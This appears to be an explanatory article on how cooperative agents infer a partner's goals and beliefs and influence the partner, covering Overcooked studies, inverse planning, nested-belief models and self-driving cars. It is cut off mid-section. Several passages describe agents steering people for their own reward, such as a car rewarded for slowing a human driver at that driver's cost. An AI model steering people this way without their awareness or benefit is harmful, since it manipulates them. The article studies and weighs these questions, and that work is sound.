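# How agents model a partner's intentions and influence the partner in cooperative tasks

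## What it means to influence a partner in a shared task

An artificial agent that shares a task with a person or another program can model its partner by inferring the partner's goals and beliefs from past actions. It can then choose its own actions partly for their effect on what the partner does next. Roboticists study this in cars that merge into traffic and robot arms that clear tables, while researchers in reinforcement learning (training software by reward) study it mostly in games. Both groups use the psychological term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and intentions to others and to predict their actions from them.

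Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) give a simple example in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a software cook to work beside a person in a simulated kitchen, in a version of the task that gave double the reward for any soup the person delivered. In one game, the person was carrying an onion while a soup sat on the stove. The software cook put a plate on the counter next to the person and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The person dropped the onion, took the plate and plated the soup.

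The software learned from recordings of people playing with each other, and Hong and colleagues confirmed that this move never occurs in them. The recordings do contain its parts, since players sometimes put an unwanted plate down on a counter and sometimes pick up a plate because it is nearby.

### States, rewards and what the agent cannot see

The state is everything about the kitchen that affects what happens next, including where each cook stands, what each is holding, and how full the pots are. An action is what a cook does in one time step. The reward is a numerical score, earned here by delivering soups. A policy is a rule that maps what the cook has seen to an action, or to a probability for each action.

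An agent working alone would look for the policy with the highest expected total reward. For a robot with a human partner, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, write the problem as

$$\pi_R^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_R} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(x_t, a^R_t, a^H_t) \;\middle|\; \pi_R, \pi_H\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a^R_t$ and $a^H_t$ are the actions of robot and human, and $\pi_R$ and $\pi_H$ are their policies. The human's action appears inside the reward, yet the robot picks only its own. If the human's policy responds to what the robot has done, though, a change in $\pi_R$ changes the human's actions as well, and a planner that maximises the whole expression will look for such changes wherever they pay. Nothing in the formula separates getting the soup made from moving the person.

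The robot also has to act without seeing $\pi_H$. Researchers usually handle this with a partially observable decision process, a model of sequential choice in which part of the state is hidden and the agent tracks it with a probability distribution called its belief. In a shared task, the hidden part includes the partner's goal. At each step, the agent sees the kitchen and the partner's latest action. It raises the probability of goals that make that action sensible and lowers the rest, a method known as inverse planning. Then it picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the goals that remain possible.

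In many models, the partner's goal is the only thing the agent cannot observe. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) makes this assumption about the user's goal. *NOPA* (2023), a method for household helpers, also splits the state into a world that both agents see and a goal that the helper must infer. The helper's expected reward in *NOPA* is the probability it assigns to the world now satisfying the partner's goal, minus a penalty for the helper's own action.

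The kind of influence an agent can plan depends on whether its model allows the partner's hidden state to change. If the model holds the partner's goal fixed, the agent can plan only to change what the partner does on the way to that goal. Hong and colleagues instead model a latent strategy, a variable that summarises how the partner is currently behaving, and let its next value depend on the agent's action. A planner with that model can discover that changing the strategy itself is worthwhile. In their example, an agent keeps a person away from one ingredient for long enough that the person stops going for it, even after the path is clear.

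### Overcooked as a test kitchen

The kitchen comes from Overcooked, a video game about cooking in teams that Carroll, Shah and colleagues turned into a research environment in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two players move on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players a reward of 20. A player has six actions: moving in one of four directions, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on the tile the player faces. One of the environment's five layouts is so cramped that the players collide, and in another neither player can finish a soup alone.

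In one example of a coordination failure, a person stands near the dishes and a cooked soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Given the layout, the best plan is for the person to fetch the onion and the agent to serve, but the person seems about to pick up a dish. An agent that expects an optimal partner will assume the person is about to turn around and will keep walking toward its own dishes. Both then go for a dish, and neither brings the onion.

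The original game is a weaker test of mind-reading than this suggests. Both players see everything, and Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that failures with new partners come mostly from unfamiliar positions. They trained ten agents separately, each playing with copies of itself. On the layout where agents did worst with new partners, pairs of copies averaged 163 points and pairs of different agents averaged 59. The researchers then started training games from positions that pairs of different agents had reached, still without training different agents together, and the averages rose to 184 and 140. An agent can therefore do well with a new partner in this game by coping with unfamiliar positions, without inferring anything about the partner.

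Their new version limits what each player can see and adds layouts where the partners must settle on a convention during the game. Older training methods did badly on these. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues had current language models write policies as program code and refine them by playing against copies. On one of the convention layouts, policies by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218 points when paired with policies from separate runs of the same model, while the best of four older methods reached 23. The generated programs model how a partner will respond, signal their intended convention, and revise it if the partner departs from it. Their partners in this kitchen were other programs, so the scores don't show how well the same code would work with people.

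### A formal definition of influence

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, define influence against a baseline. The robot starts with some policy $\pi_R^0$ and the human with a policy $\pi_H^0$. A new robot policy $\pi_R'$ is influential if

- it has a higher expected cumulative reward than $\pi_R^0$, and
- the human follows a policy different from $\pi_H^0$ when interacting with it.

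The running example is a robot car whose goal is to keep traffic at a safe speed. It had planned to stay in the right lane while an aggressive driver sped along the left. If it merges into the left lane and the driver slows down, the merge counts as influence because it has changed the driver's policy and increased the robot's reward. A clumsy robot that people learn to walk around doesn't qualify, because it gains nothing from the change in their behaviour. A robot that learns to chop faster while its partner carries on as before doesn't qualify either.

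Read literally, both conditions could hold by coincidence. For example, the robot might chop faster while the person happens to take a new route around it. Elsewhere in the paper, Sagheb and colleagues connect the two conditions by describing influence as altering the human's strategy in ways that increase the robot's reward. Showing influence in this stronger sense requires evidence that the robot's reward increased because the human changed strategy.

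Hong and colleagues tested this in a version of the kitchen where all-tomato soups earned double points. Their best agent outscored its rivals when each played with people. They then paired every agent with a scripted cook that always fetched onions, whatever anyone else did. All the agents scored roughly the same, so the best agent's advantage had depended on having a partner whose behavior could change.

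The reward in the definition belongs to the robot. In one driving study, Sagheb and colleagues rewarded a robot car for slowing down a human driver, who scored points for progress along the road. A driver who yields in that study has clearly been influenced, but loses progress as a result. Teammates in a kitchen share a reward, so they have no open conflict, but a person may care about things that the score leaves out.

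The definition doesn't depend on consent, awareness, benefit to the person or intent, although Sagheb and colleagues call influence "intentional change" in their abstract. The plate episode counts as influence whether or not the person who took the plate noticed why it was there. Whether it was manipulation (influence that people judge illegitimate) is a separate question. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent using their method will steer people toward doing worse if it has the wrong objective or a wrong picture of the world.

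### Influence that depends on the partner

An agent's influence is conditional when it decides whether or how to steer a partner based on what it has inferred about that partner. The cook with the plate does not meet this standard. Its policy used the visible state of the kitchen, including where the person stood, but did not separately estimate what the person was trying to do.

The agent in the tomato kitchen used a neural network to estimate its partner's latent strategy from the last few steps of play. The agent's policy took this estimate as an extra input. While the estimate indicated that the partner was heading for the onions, the agent stood in the way. Once the partner turned toward the tomatoes, the agent went back to its own work.

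A made-up example shows why the estimate matters. Suppose an ordinary soup earns 20 points, an all-tomato soup earns 40, and the agent loses 6 points from its own cooking when it blocks. Let $b$ be the agent's probability that the partner is heading for the onions, and $\alpha$ the probability that a blocked partner switches to tomatoes. Blocking then gains $20b\alpha - 6$ points on average, so it is worthwhile only if $b\alpha$ is above 0.3. If the partner switches half the time, the agent should block once it is more than 60% sure about the onions. If the partner switches only a quarter of the time, blocking loses points on average even when the agent is certain.

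The quantity $b$ describes what the partner wants, at least for the moment. The network in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) estimates this as a probability for each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion. When the probabilities are close together, the agent may do better to find out more before it acts. The cooking robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) is designed to do this. Pancakes and muffins both start with batter, so the robot learns little about the person's goal from watching them mix it. It therefore steers the person toward points where different recipes call for different next steps, and weighs the information it expects to gain there against progress on the meal. In the tomato kitchen, an unsure agent might leave both paths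 open and see which way the partner turns.

A partner who is mistaken about the world may need a different kind of influence. Suppose the person would happily use tomatoes but thinks there are none left. Telling them where the tomatoes are would be enough, whereas blocking the onions would leave them with nothing to do. *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that knows a glass is in the cabinet while its human partner thinks it is in the fridge. The paper's assistant, tested in Overcooked and a household simulator, offers a fact when doing so would change the person's plan enough to justify speaking.

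People also hold beliefs about the agent. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, built a car controller that tracks how assertive or defensive the human driver thinks the car is, because drivers who expect a car to give way tend to exploit it. The controller chooses its manoeuvres partly to change that impression, while balancing this against behaving predictably enough to keep the driver's trust. The same problem can arise when an agent and a person cook together. If the person never plates a soup because the agent always does, the agent reinforces that expectation each time it plates one. It might break the expectation by putting the plate down and walking away.

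The remaining quantity, $\alpha$, is the partner's readiness to change course, which Nikolaidis and colleagues call adaptability. In their example, a user steers a robot arm by joystick toward one bottle, but the robot rates another bottle as the better choice. The arm first moves straight ahead and observes the user's inputs. If the user starts to follow the arm, it guides them to the better bottle, but if they keep steering toward their own choice, the arm goes there instead. With a cook who won't give up onions, the equivalent response is to leave the path clear and make tomato soup in another pot.

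Partners can act the same way for different reasons. A cook walking toward the onions may want onion soup, may think the tomatoes are gone, or may expect the other cook to handle the tomatoes. An observer can't tell from the walk alone which reason applies or how the cook would react to being blocked. An agent that misjudges either will choose the wrong way to influence its partner.

Researchers also disagree about how much a cooperative agent should steer its partner. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues argue that a car's actions change what other drivers do whether or not the car accounts for this, so it should include their reactions in its planning. Nikolaidis and colleagues would have the agent guide a partner who seems willing to adapt and follow one who does not. Another view is that the agent should influence the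 person by exchanging information, as Ying and colleagues' assistant does, and let the person decide how to use it. The most restrictive position is that designers should give the agent an objective that does not reward it for changing the person.

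## How an agent infers a partner's goals and beliefs from actions

Inverse planning estimates a partner's goal by judging how sensible their actions would be under each possible goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as an account of how people interpret each other's movements.

The agent begins with a list of candidate goals and a probability for each. For every goal $g$ on the list, it works out the value $Q_g(s,a)$ of each action $a$ the partner could take in state $s$, meaning the total reward that someone with that goal can expect if they take the action and plan well afterwards. A perfect planner would always choose the action with the highest value. Real partners dither and misjudge distances, so most models assume that the partner is only noisily rational:

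$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s,a')\big)}$$

The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, but bad actions remain possible. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly value matters. At $\beta = 0$ the partner acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the partner almost always takes the best action. Bayes' rule then combines the starting probabilities with everything the agent has seen so far:

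$$P(g \mid a_1, \dots, a_t) \;\propto\; P(g) \prod_{k=1}^{t} P(a_k \mid s_k, g)$$

### Onion or tomato

Suppose the onions are on the left, the tomatoes are on the right, and the partner can only step left or right. A step toward the ingredient the partner wants is worth 2 units, and a step away is worth 0. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a step left a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88, if the partner wants onion soup, and 0.12 if the partner wants tomato soup.

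Each step left multiplies the odds of onion by $e^2$, about 7.4. If the agent starts out undecided, one step left raises the probability of onion from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98. A step back to the right would then return it to 0.88.

These answers depend on what the agent assumed beforehand. If it knew that this cook makes tomato soup four days out of five, the first step to the left would raise the probability of onion soup from 0.2 to only 0.65. If it instead considered the two soups equally likely but set $\beta$ to 0.5, because this cook often wanders, the same step would raise the probability of onion soup to 0.73.

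Suppose the partner stepped left only because a crate blocked the path to the right, and the agent doesn't know about the crate. A cook who wanted tomatoes would also have gone left to get around it. The two steps therefore don't provide evidence about which soup the partner is making, and the probability of onion should still be 0.5, but the agent's estimate is 0.98.

The mistake can lead the agent to steer its partner when it shouldn't. In the earlier example, blocking the onions lost 6 points and a switch to tomatoes gained 20. If half of blocked partners switch, an agent with a belief of 0.98 expects to gain 3.8 points by blocking, but at the correct belief of 0.5, blocking loses 1 point on average.

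Watching for longer makes this worse, since each further step left makes the agent more certain. It helps if the agent considers that the crate might be blocking the partner's path. If the agent allows a 10% chance that left is the only way to go, two steps left bring its probability that the partner wants the onion to 0.88 instead of 0.98. A third step leaves the probability at 0.88, because a blocked path would also produce a long run of steps to the left.

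### Inferring beliefs along with goals

The partner can also be wrong about the kitchen, like a cook who thinks the tomatoes have run out. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended inverse planning to such cases. In its main scenario, a hungry student leaves his office for lunch. There are three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots, and he can see only the nearer spot, where the Korean truck is parked. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the other spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck would be there, although it never appears.

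To reproduce that conclusion, the model has to infer several hidden things at once. Let $D$ be the student's desires, $B_0$ his belief when he sets out, $O$ what he sees on the way, $B_1$ his belief after seeing it, and $S$ the actual situation. Given his action $A$,

$$\Pr(B_0, B_1, D, O, S \mid A) \;\propto\; \Pr(A \mid B_1, D)\,\Pr(B_1 \mid O, B_0)\,\Pr(O \mid S)\,\Pr(B_0, D, S)$$

The last factor holds the observer's starting assumptions. $\Pr(O \mid S)$ depends on lines of sight, since the student sees whatever no building hides from him. $\Pr(B_1 \mid O, B_0)$ describes how a rational person would revise his belief after seeing it. $\Pr(A \mid B_1, D)$ is the noisily rational choice from before, except that the student now plans for the world he believes he is in. Desire and belief constrain each other in this calculation, because walking past the Korean truck is only sensible if he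 prefers something else and thinks he may find it around the corner.

Baker and colleagues compared the model with human judgement in two experiments. In the first, 16 people watched animations of 73 scenarios and rated what the student wanted and what he had believed at the start. In the second, 176 people saw only a path through a building and had to work out where three food carts stood by inferring what the walker must have seen. The researchers also tested three simpler models. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average answers.

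| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs no effort | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion cues, with weights that the researchers fitted to people's ratings of belief, matched those ratings about as well as the full model did. They did much worse on desires and on the carts. A model that leaves out false beliefs was also worse at inferring desires, so an agent that only cares about its partner's goal still has reason to track the partner's beliefs.

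These correlations measure agreement with onlookers. Nobody could check whether the onlookers had read the student correctly, because he was a triangle on a screen. Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, had already noted that people expect others to behave rationally, and explain their actions on that basis, whether or not they do. Baker and colleagues think that people probably do plan well when they walk toward food, but that onlookers may credit them with too much rationality in other situations. An agent that copies the onlookers' reasoning would also copy any such mistake.

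Watching a partner also takes time that the agent could spend on the task. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a treasure hunt in which the player needed an amulet from one of several wizards. The player didn't know which wizard had it, but a second character did. Each turn, the player could watch that character take a step for a small penalty or move for a larger one. The paper's model infers the character's goal, simulates where it will go next, and watches only if the expected savings from the information exceed the penalty for watching. The amount of watching it predicted on each map correlated at 0.83 with how much people watched. On one map, both people and the model stopped watching once the character was clearly heading for a treasure that required a different route, because its later steps wouldn't help them. Overall,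 people watched slightly longer than the model, possibly to make sure that the character's last step hadn't been a mistake.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A partner in a kitchen may well be thinking about the agent, unlike the student with the food trucks, who isn't thinking about the person watching him. For example, a person might never plate a soup because the agent always does. The agent can discover this reason only if it represents what the person believes about the agent.

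*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) gives the standard formal treatment. In its interactive version of the partially observable decision process, the agent assigns a probability to each combination of a state of the world and a model of the other agent. That model can be as simple as a fixed chance of each action, or it can be a full decision-maker with its own preferences and beliefs, possibly including beliefs about the first agent.

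Agents could model each other's models of each other forever, so researchers define these models in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of its partner. A level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, so it can represent what its partner expects it to do. The food-truck observer is at level 1 because it models a student who isn't modelling anyone.

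They illustrate this with a game with two doors. Behind one is a prize worth 10 points, and behind the other is a tiger that loses the player 100 points. A player can give up a point to listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. In the two-player version, the tiger may move whenever either player opens a door. If one player has heard two growls from the left and the other then opens a door, those growls no longer indicate where the tiger is. Players hear doors creak, but not reliably, so it helps to predict when the other player is about to open one, which depends on what that player has heard so far.

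After each step, the agent therefore has to add two things to an ordinary belief update. It predicts what the partner did under every model of the partner it still considers possible, and it revises the beliefs inside each model to match what the partner may have observed.

The amount of computation multiplies with each level of reasoning because predicting a partner means solving the partner's own planning problem. With ten candidate models per level, a level-1 agent has about ten such problems to solve. A level-2 agent has about a hundred, because each of its ten candidates also considers ten models, and a level-3 agent has about a thousand. The number grows as $M^l$ for $M$ models per level and $l$ levels. Each problem is a partially observable decision process, which is hard to solve even on its own. Stopping at a low level limits the computation, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out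 that the agent may then fail to predict someone who reasons more deeply than it does.

They also assume that one agent can influence another's beliefs only indirectly, by changing what the other will observe and update on.

### Working out who is doing which job

In much kitchen work, both cooks want the same meal and only need to know who is doing what. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Many Cooks*, applied inverse planning to this problem with a method called Bayesian Delegation. The agent lists every way of assigning the cooks to the jobs that are currently possible. If the jobs are chopping a tomato and chopping a lettuce, two cooks give four assignments, including two in which both work on the same item. For an assignment $ta$ and a history $H$ of states and actions,

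$$P(ta \mid H) \;\propto\; P(ta) \prod_{t} \prod_{i} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^{*}_{\mathcal{T}_i}(s_t, a_{i,t})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{T}_i$ is the job that $ta$ gives to cook $i$, and $Q^{*}$ is the value of the cook's action for finishing that job. Assignments made up of quick jobs start with more probability. The agent picks the most probable assignment and does its own part of it. If the cooks have different jobs, it plans around the other's likely path. If they share one, it imagines a single planner controlling both of them and carries out its own half of the plan.

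The agent infers its own job the same way it infers its partner's, using what anyone present could have seen and ignoring its own private intentions. Two agents that do this will usually reach similar conclusions without talking.

Wu and colleagues compared the method with four simpler agents in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. The table shows the average number of time steps each team needed, with a limit of 100. The first two columns are for teams of identical agents. The last column is for pairs of different agents and comes from an earlier version of the work, *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020).

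| Agent | Two alike | Three alike | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Starts with all assignments equally likely | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Never updates from what others do | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Never shares a job | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Ignores the other cooks | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

The agent in the third row starts with sensible probabilities but doesn't update them by watching its partners. With two cooks, it is only 2.3 steps slower than the full method, a difference about the size of the statistical error. Most of the full method's lead with two cooks therefore comes from good initial guesses and the ability to share a job. Watching matters more with three cooks, where it saves about seven steps. It also matters when two cooks make a salad that can be assembled in three different orders and neither cook can reach everything. In that task,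 agents that didn't update often got stuck because one held a plate, the other held lettuce, and neither put anything down.

The advantage from inference is smaller still when the partner doesn't reason the same way. Paired with the cook that ignores everyone, Bayesian Delegation took 58.9 steps, the agent with even starting probabilities took 60.7, and the one that never updates took 63.3. Bayesian Delegation can infer what a partner who keeps getting in the way is doing, but it can't plan to change that behaviour, because it picks the most likely assignment and acts in line with it.

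Wu and colleagues also showed short scenes from these kitchens to 60 people, who judged which job each cook was doing as the scene went on. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements better than any of the four simpler agents. But when an agent using it has to pass both a lettuce and a tomato over a counter, it can't tell after passing the lettuce, as a person could, that its part of the lettuce job is over and it could fetch the tomato.

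### Learning to read a partner from experience

Inverse planning requires a hand-written list of possible goals and a planner that can solve the task for each one. Many real tasks have neither, so other researchers train a neural network to summarise the partner's behaviour instead.

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, did this for agents that meet the same partner repeatedly. One network, the encoder, takes the record $\tau^{i-1}$ of the last meeting and compresses it into a short list of numbers, $z^i$. This is the agent's estimate of the latent strategy the partner will use next time. Nobody can tell the encoder what the partner's strategy really was, so a second network, the decoder, has to use $z^i$ to predict what will happen in the next meeting. The researchers train both networks together to maximise

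$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log p\big(s^i_{t+1}, r^i_t \mid s^i_t, a^i_t, z^i\big)$$

where $s$, $a$ and $r$ are the states, actions and rewards the agent experiences. If the partner's strategy affects what happens to the agent, the encoder has to capture it for the predictions to come out right.

The method was tested on air hockey between two robot arms. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last blocked, and the blocker couldn't see where it was aiming. As the blocker, a standard learning agent without an encoder ended up guarding one half of the table and stopped 44% of shots, while the agent with the encoder stopped 91%. Because its last block determined the next shot, the agent with the encoder could also learn to choose blocks that drew shots toward the left, where a stop earned a bonus.

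The numbers in $z$ have no labels, so a designer can't read off "wants onions" or "thinks the tomatoes are gone". The encoder also isn't trained to distinguish two motives that lead to the same behaviour. These numbers are enough to predict what the partner does in situations like those in training, but they are less useful for deciding whether to tell the partner something or to get in their way.

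Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, studied how an agent can coordinate with partners it has never encountered and often can't see. In their version of a burrito kitchen, each cook sees only the seven-by-seven square of cells around itself. The agent has a separate memory that estimates where the partner is, what it will do in the next few steps, and what it tends to do over a longer period. During training, this memory learns from logs of what partners did while out of view. It also learns that a partner can't have moved farther than the time since the last sighting allows. During play, the memory uses only the agent's own view, and it passes its estimates to the policy along with a measure of its uncertainty about the partner's location.

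With twelve unfamiliar partners, the agent averaged 249 points in an open kitchen, compared with 166 for the best earlier method. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 126 and 77. On a layout that forces the cooks to depend on each other, they were 25.4 and 24.0, a difference well within the error. When 66 people played with this agent and two of the earlier agents, they scored highest with this one and most often ranked it first.

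Yang and colleagues also trained the agent with a more varied set of simulated partners than earlier methods had used, and the memory's benefit depended on this variety. In the open kitchen, adding the memory raised the score from 182 to 249 when the agent had trained with the varied partners, but only from 163 to 183 when it had trained with the older set. Blanking out the memory's message during play hurt performance most with the partners who spent the most time out of sight, as one would expect if the agent was using it to keep track of them. The memory tracks the partner's position and movements but does not represent why the partner is going somewhere, even though the paper's title includes the word "intention."

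*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross et al., 2024) uses a language model to write hypotheses about another agent's strategy and goals in plain language. The system scores each hypothesis by how well it predicts what the other agent does next, then keeps the best ones and refines them. The score plays roughly the same role as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, but nobody has to fix the list of hypotheses in advance. A language model could suggest the crate in the path as a reason for the agent's action even if the designer had never thought of it.

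*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests using the same scoring to audit agents. In its example, an inventory agent wrongly expects a pricing agent to cut prices to raise demand. Engineers could log such forecasts over many simulated runs and check how often they come true. A hypothesis can score well and still be wrong about the motive, because explanations that predict the same actions get the same score.

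### When the model of the partner is wrong

All these methods require the truth to be among the possibilities the agent considers, because Bayes' rule only ranks those possibilities against each other. If the partner is walking left to wash their hands, an agent that knows only about onion and tomato soup will still be 98% sure that the goal is onion soup.

A partial safeguard is to add a candidate for a partner the agent doesn't understand. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's framework allows for one that takes every action with equal probability. Suppose the partner steps left, right, left and right again. With only two candidates, the agent stays at 50% for each soup. With the random partner as a third candidate and equal starting probabilities, the agent puts 74% on it and has good reason not to start steering. The random candidate wouldn't help the agent recognize the person washing their hands,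 because that person walks left as steadily as someone making onion soup, and after two steps the agent would still put 75% on onion.

Learned methods have the same problem, though less visibly, because the possibilities they consider come from the partners they trained with. Yang and colleagues trained a new agent for each kitchen layout, so their results don't show whether what an agent learned about partners in one kitchen would carry over to another.

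The agent also needs a roughly correct idea of how people make mistakes. If it uses $\beta = 1$ for a careless partner whose true value is 0.25, then after two steps left it will be 98% sure that the partner wants onions, when the evidence supports only 73%. $\beta$ is hard to get right. Baker and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both chose it to fit observers' judgements, so it reflects how many mistakes observers expect, which may differ from how many the partner makes. A single number also can't describe someone who makes the same mistake every time, so the agent will mistake a cook who always goes left out of habit for one who strongly prefers onions.

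Xie and colleagues trained a hockey robot against a robot striker, and it learned to stop the puck with the edges of its paddle. Human shots were less precise, and the robot missed too many of them for the researchers to run the test they had planned. A simpler version, which predicted the opponent's strategy but didn't try to influence it, played one human expert. It stopped 29 of 40 shots, while an agent without an encoder stopped 18.

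Finally, the partner's goal has to stay the same or change in a way the agent's model allows for. An agent that treats the goal as fixed becomes very slow to notice a change. After ten steps left, the onion-or-tomato agent would need to see ten steps right just to return to 50%. If it instead assumes a one-in-twenty chance that the partner switches soups before each step, it recovers much faster. The first step right lowers its probability of onion to 69%, and the second lowers it to 22%. But it never becomes quite as certain about a partner who hasn't switched.

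Allowing for random switches doesn't help predict a partner who changes strategy in response to the agent. Xie and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that slows down to make the driver behind it slow down too. This works the first time, but if the driver saw no reason for it, they may overtake the car the next time they meet it. Their encoder can learn this pattern because it predicts the partner's next strategy from the whole last meeting, including the agent's own behaviour. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) uses a similar encoder and adds a reward for keeping the partner's strategy the same from one meeting to the next. The agent's model then becomes more accurate partly because the agent has made the partner easier to predict.

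## The view that an agent should plan through its partner's reactions

Sadigh and colleagues argue for deliberate influence on the grounds that whatever an agent does near a person affects what the person does next. Self-driving cars traditionally predicted where other drivers would go and planned to stay out of their way. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes how this leads to cars that get stuck at four-way stops or never get to merge onto a highway.

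When a human driver wants to merge, they edge toward the lane, and the car behind slows down to let them in. A planner that treats the car behind as a moving obstacle can't find this manoeuvre, because it predicts the same path for that car whatever the planner does. Supporters of this view conclude that an agent should predict how its partner will respond to each plan it considers, and take those responses into account when choosing a plan.

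They make the same argument about partners who share the agent's goal but pursue it badly. In one study Dragan summarises, a robot hands a person an object that the person then has to put down somewhere else. People tend to grasp it in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist their arm or change their grip at the end. The robot predicts this short-sighted choice and holds the object so that the most comfortable grasp at the handover also works well at the destination. A robot that ignored its effect on people would still influence how they grasped the object, but without regard for where they had to put it.

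The reward in that study was the person's own comfort, so it is an easy case to defend. Hong and colleagues describe a similar role for software that has information its partner lacks. It can act as an implicit coach, helping people find better strategies.

### Planning through a driver's best response

In principle, the car and the driver are playing a game in which each tries to anticipate the other. Dragan gives three reasons for not solving that game directly. The computation is too large, there may be many equilibria with no way to tell which one the driver has in mind, and people don't make everyday decisions this way. Sadigh and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the driver treats the car's plan as fixed and responds to it as well as possible:

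$$\mathbf{u}_H^{*}(\mathbf{u}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H)$$

$$\mathbf{u}_R^{*} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R\big(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^{*}(\mathbf{u}_R)\big)$$

Here $x^0$ is the current state of the road, $\mathbf{u}_R$ and $\mathbf{u}_H$ are short sequences of steering and acceleration by the car and the driver, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ are their total rewards. The first line gives the driver's predicted response to a given plan, and the second gives the plan that earns the car the highest reward under that predicted response. The optimisation is nested because the car must solve the driver's problem for every plan it evaluates. The car carries out only the first action of the best plan, then observes the new state of the road and replans.

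The car also needs an estimate of what drivers want. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) represents this as $R_H$, a weighted sum of features such as distance to other cars and to the lane edges. The researchers recorded people in a driving simulator and used the noisily rational model from inverse planning to look for the weights that best explained how they drove.

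The nested version can change the car's decision. In a made-up example, a successful merge is worth 5 points to the car, a collision is worth −100, and waiting is worth 0. If the car expects the driver behind to keep going at the same speed, it predicts a collision and waits. If it predicts that the driver would rather brake than crash, it merges and gains 5 points. But if there is a probability $p$ that the driver is distracted and won't brake, merging is worth $5(1-p) - 100p$, which is positive only when $p$ is below about 4.8%. Sadigh shows that the car gives up the merge when it senses that the driver is distracted.

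In the 2016 work, the car merged ahead of people, which made them slow down. It blocked two lanes to get a driver to move to a third. At a four-way stop, it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals, but the designers had chosen some of the effects. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) points out that the car's reward included a penalty on the human's speed, so slowing the person down increased the reward. At the intersection, according to Dragan, the car's reward was higher if the person went through first. The planner worked out how to produce the effect, for example by reversing a little to make it safer for the other driver to go.

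People then drove alongside the car in a simulator. Their behaviour gave the car significantly higher reward when it planned through their reactions than when it treated them as obstacles. This is good evidence that the model could predict and change what drivers did. The comparison uses the car's own reward, so it doesn't show whether the drivers were better off.

Treating people as obstacles is also a weak baseline, because an agent can adapt to people without trying to change them. In a study Dragan reports, 234 people solved route-planning puzzles with a robot that assumed they would follow the best joint plan. Whenever they did something else, the robot recomputed the plan from where they were. Teams finished significantly faster than with a robot that stuck to its original plan, and people preferred the one that adapted. Those players shared a goal with the robot, whereas drivers have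 their own destinations, so the same approach might not help a car merge. Still, some of the benefit of modelling people may come from adapting to them rather than influencing them.

The car can also use its actions to find out what kind of driver it is dealing with. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, added a reward for becoming less uncertain about the driver, for example about their driving style or how much attention they were paying. With $b_t$ as the car's belief at time $t$ and $\mathcal{H}$ as its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the reward is

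$$r_R = \mathcal{H}(b_t) - \mathcal{H}(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

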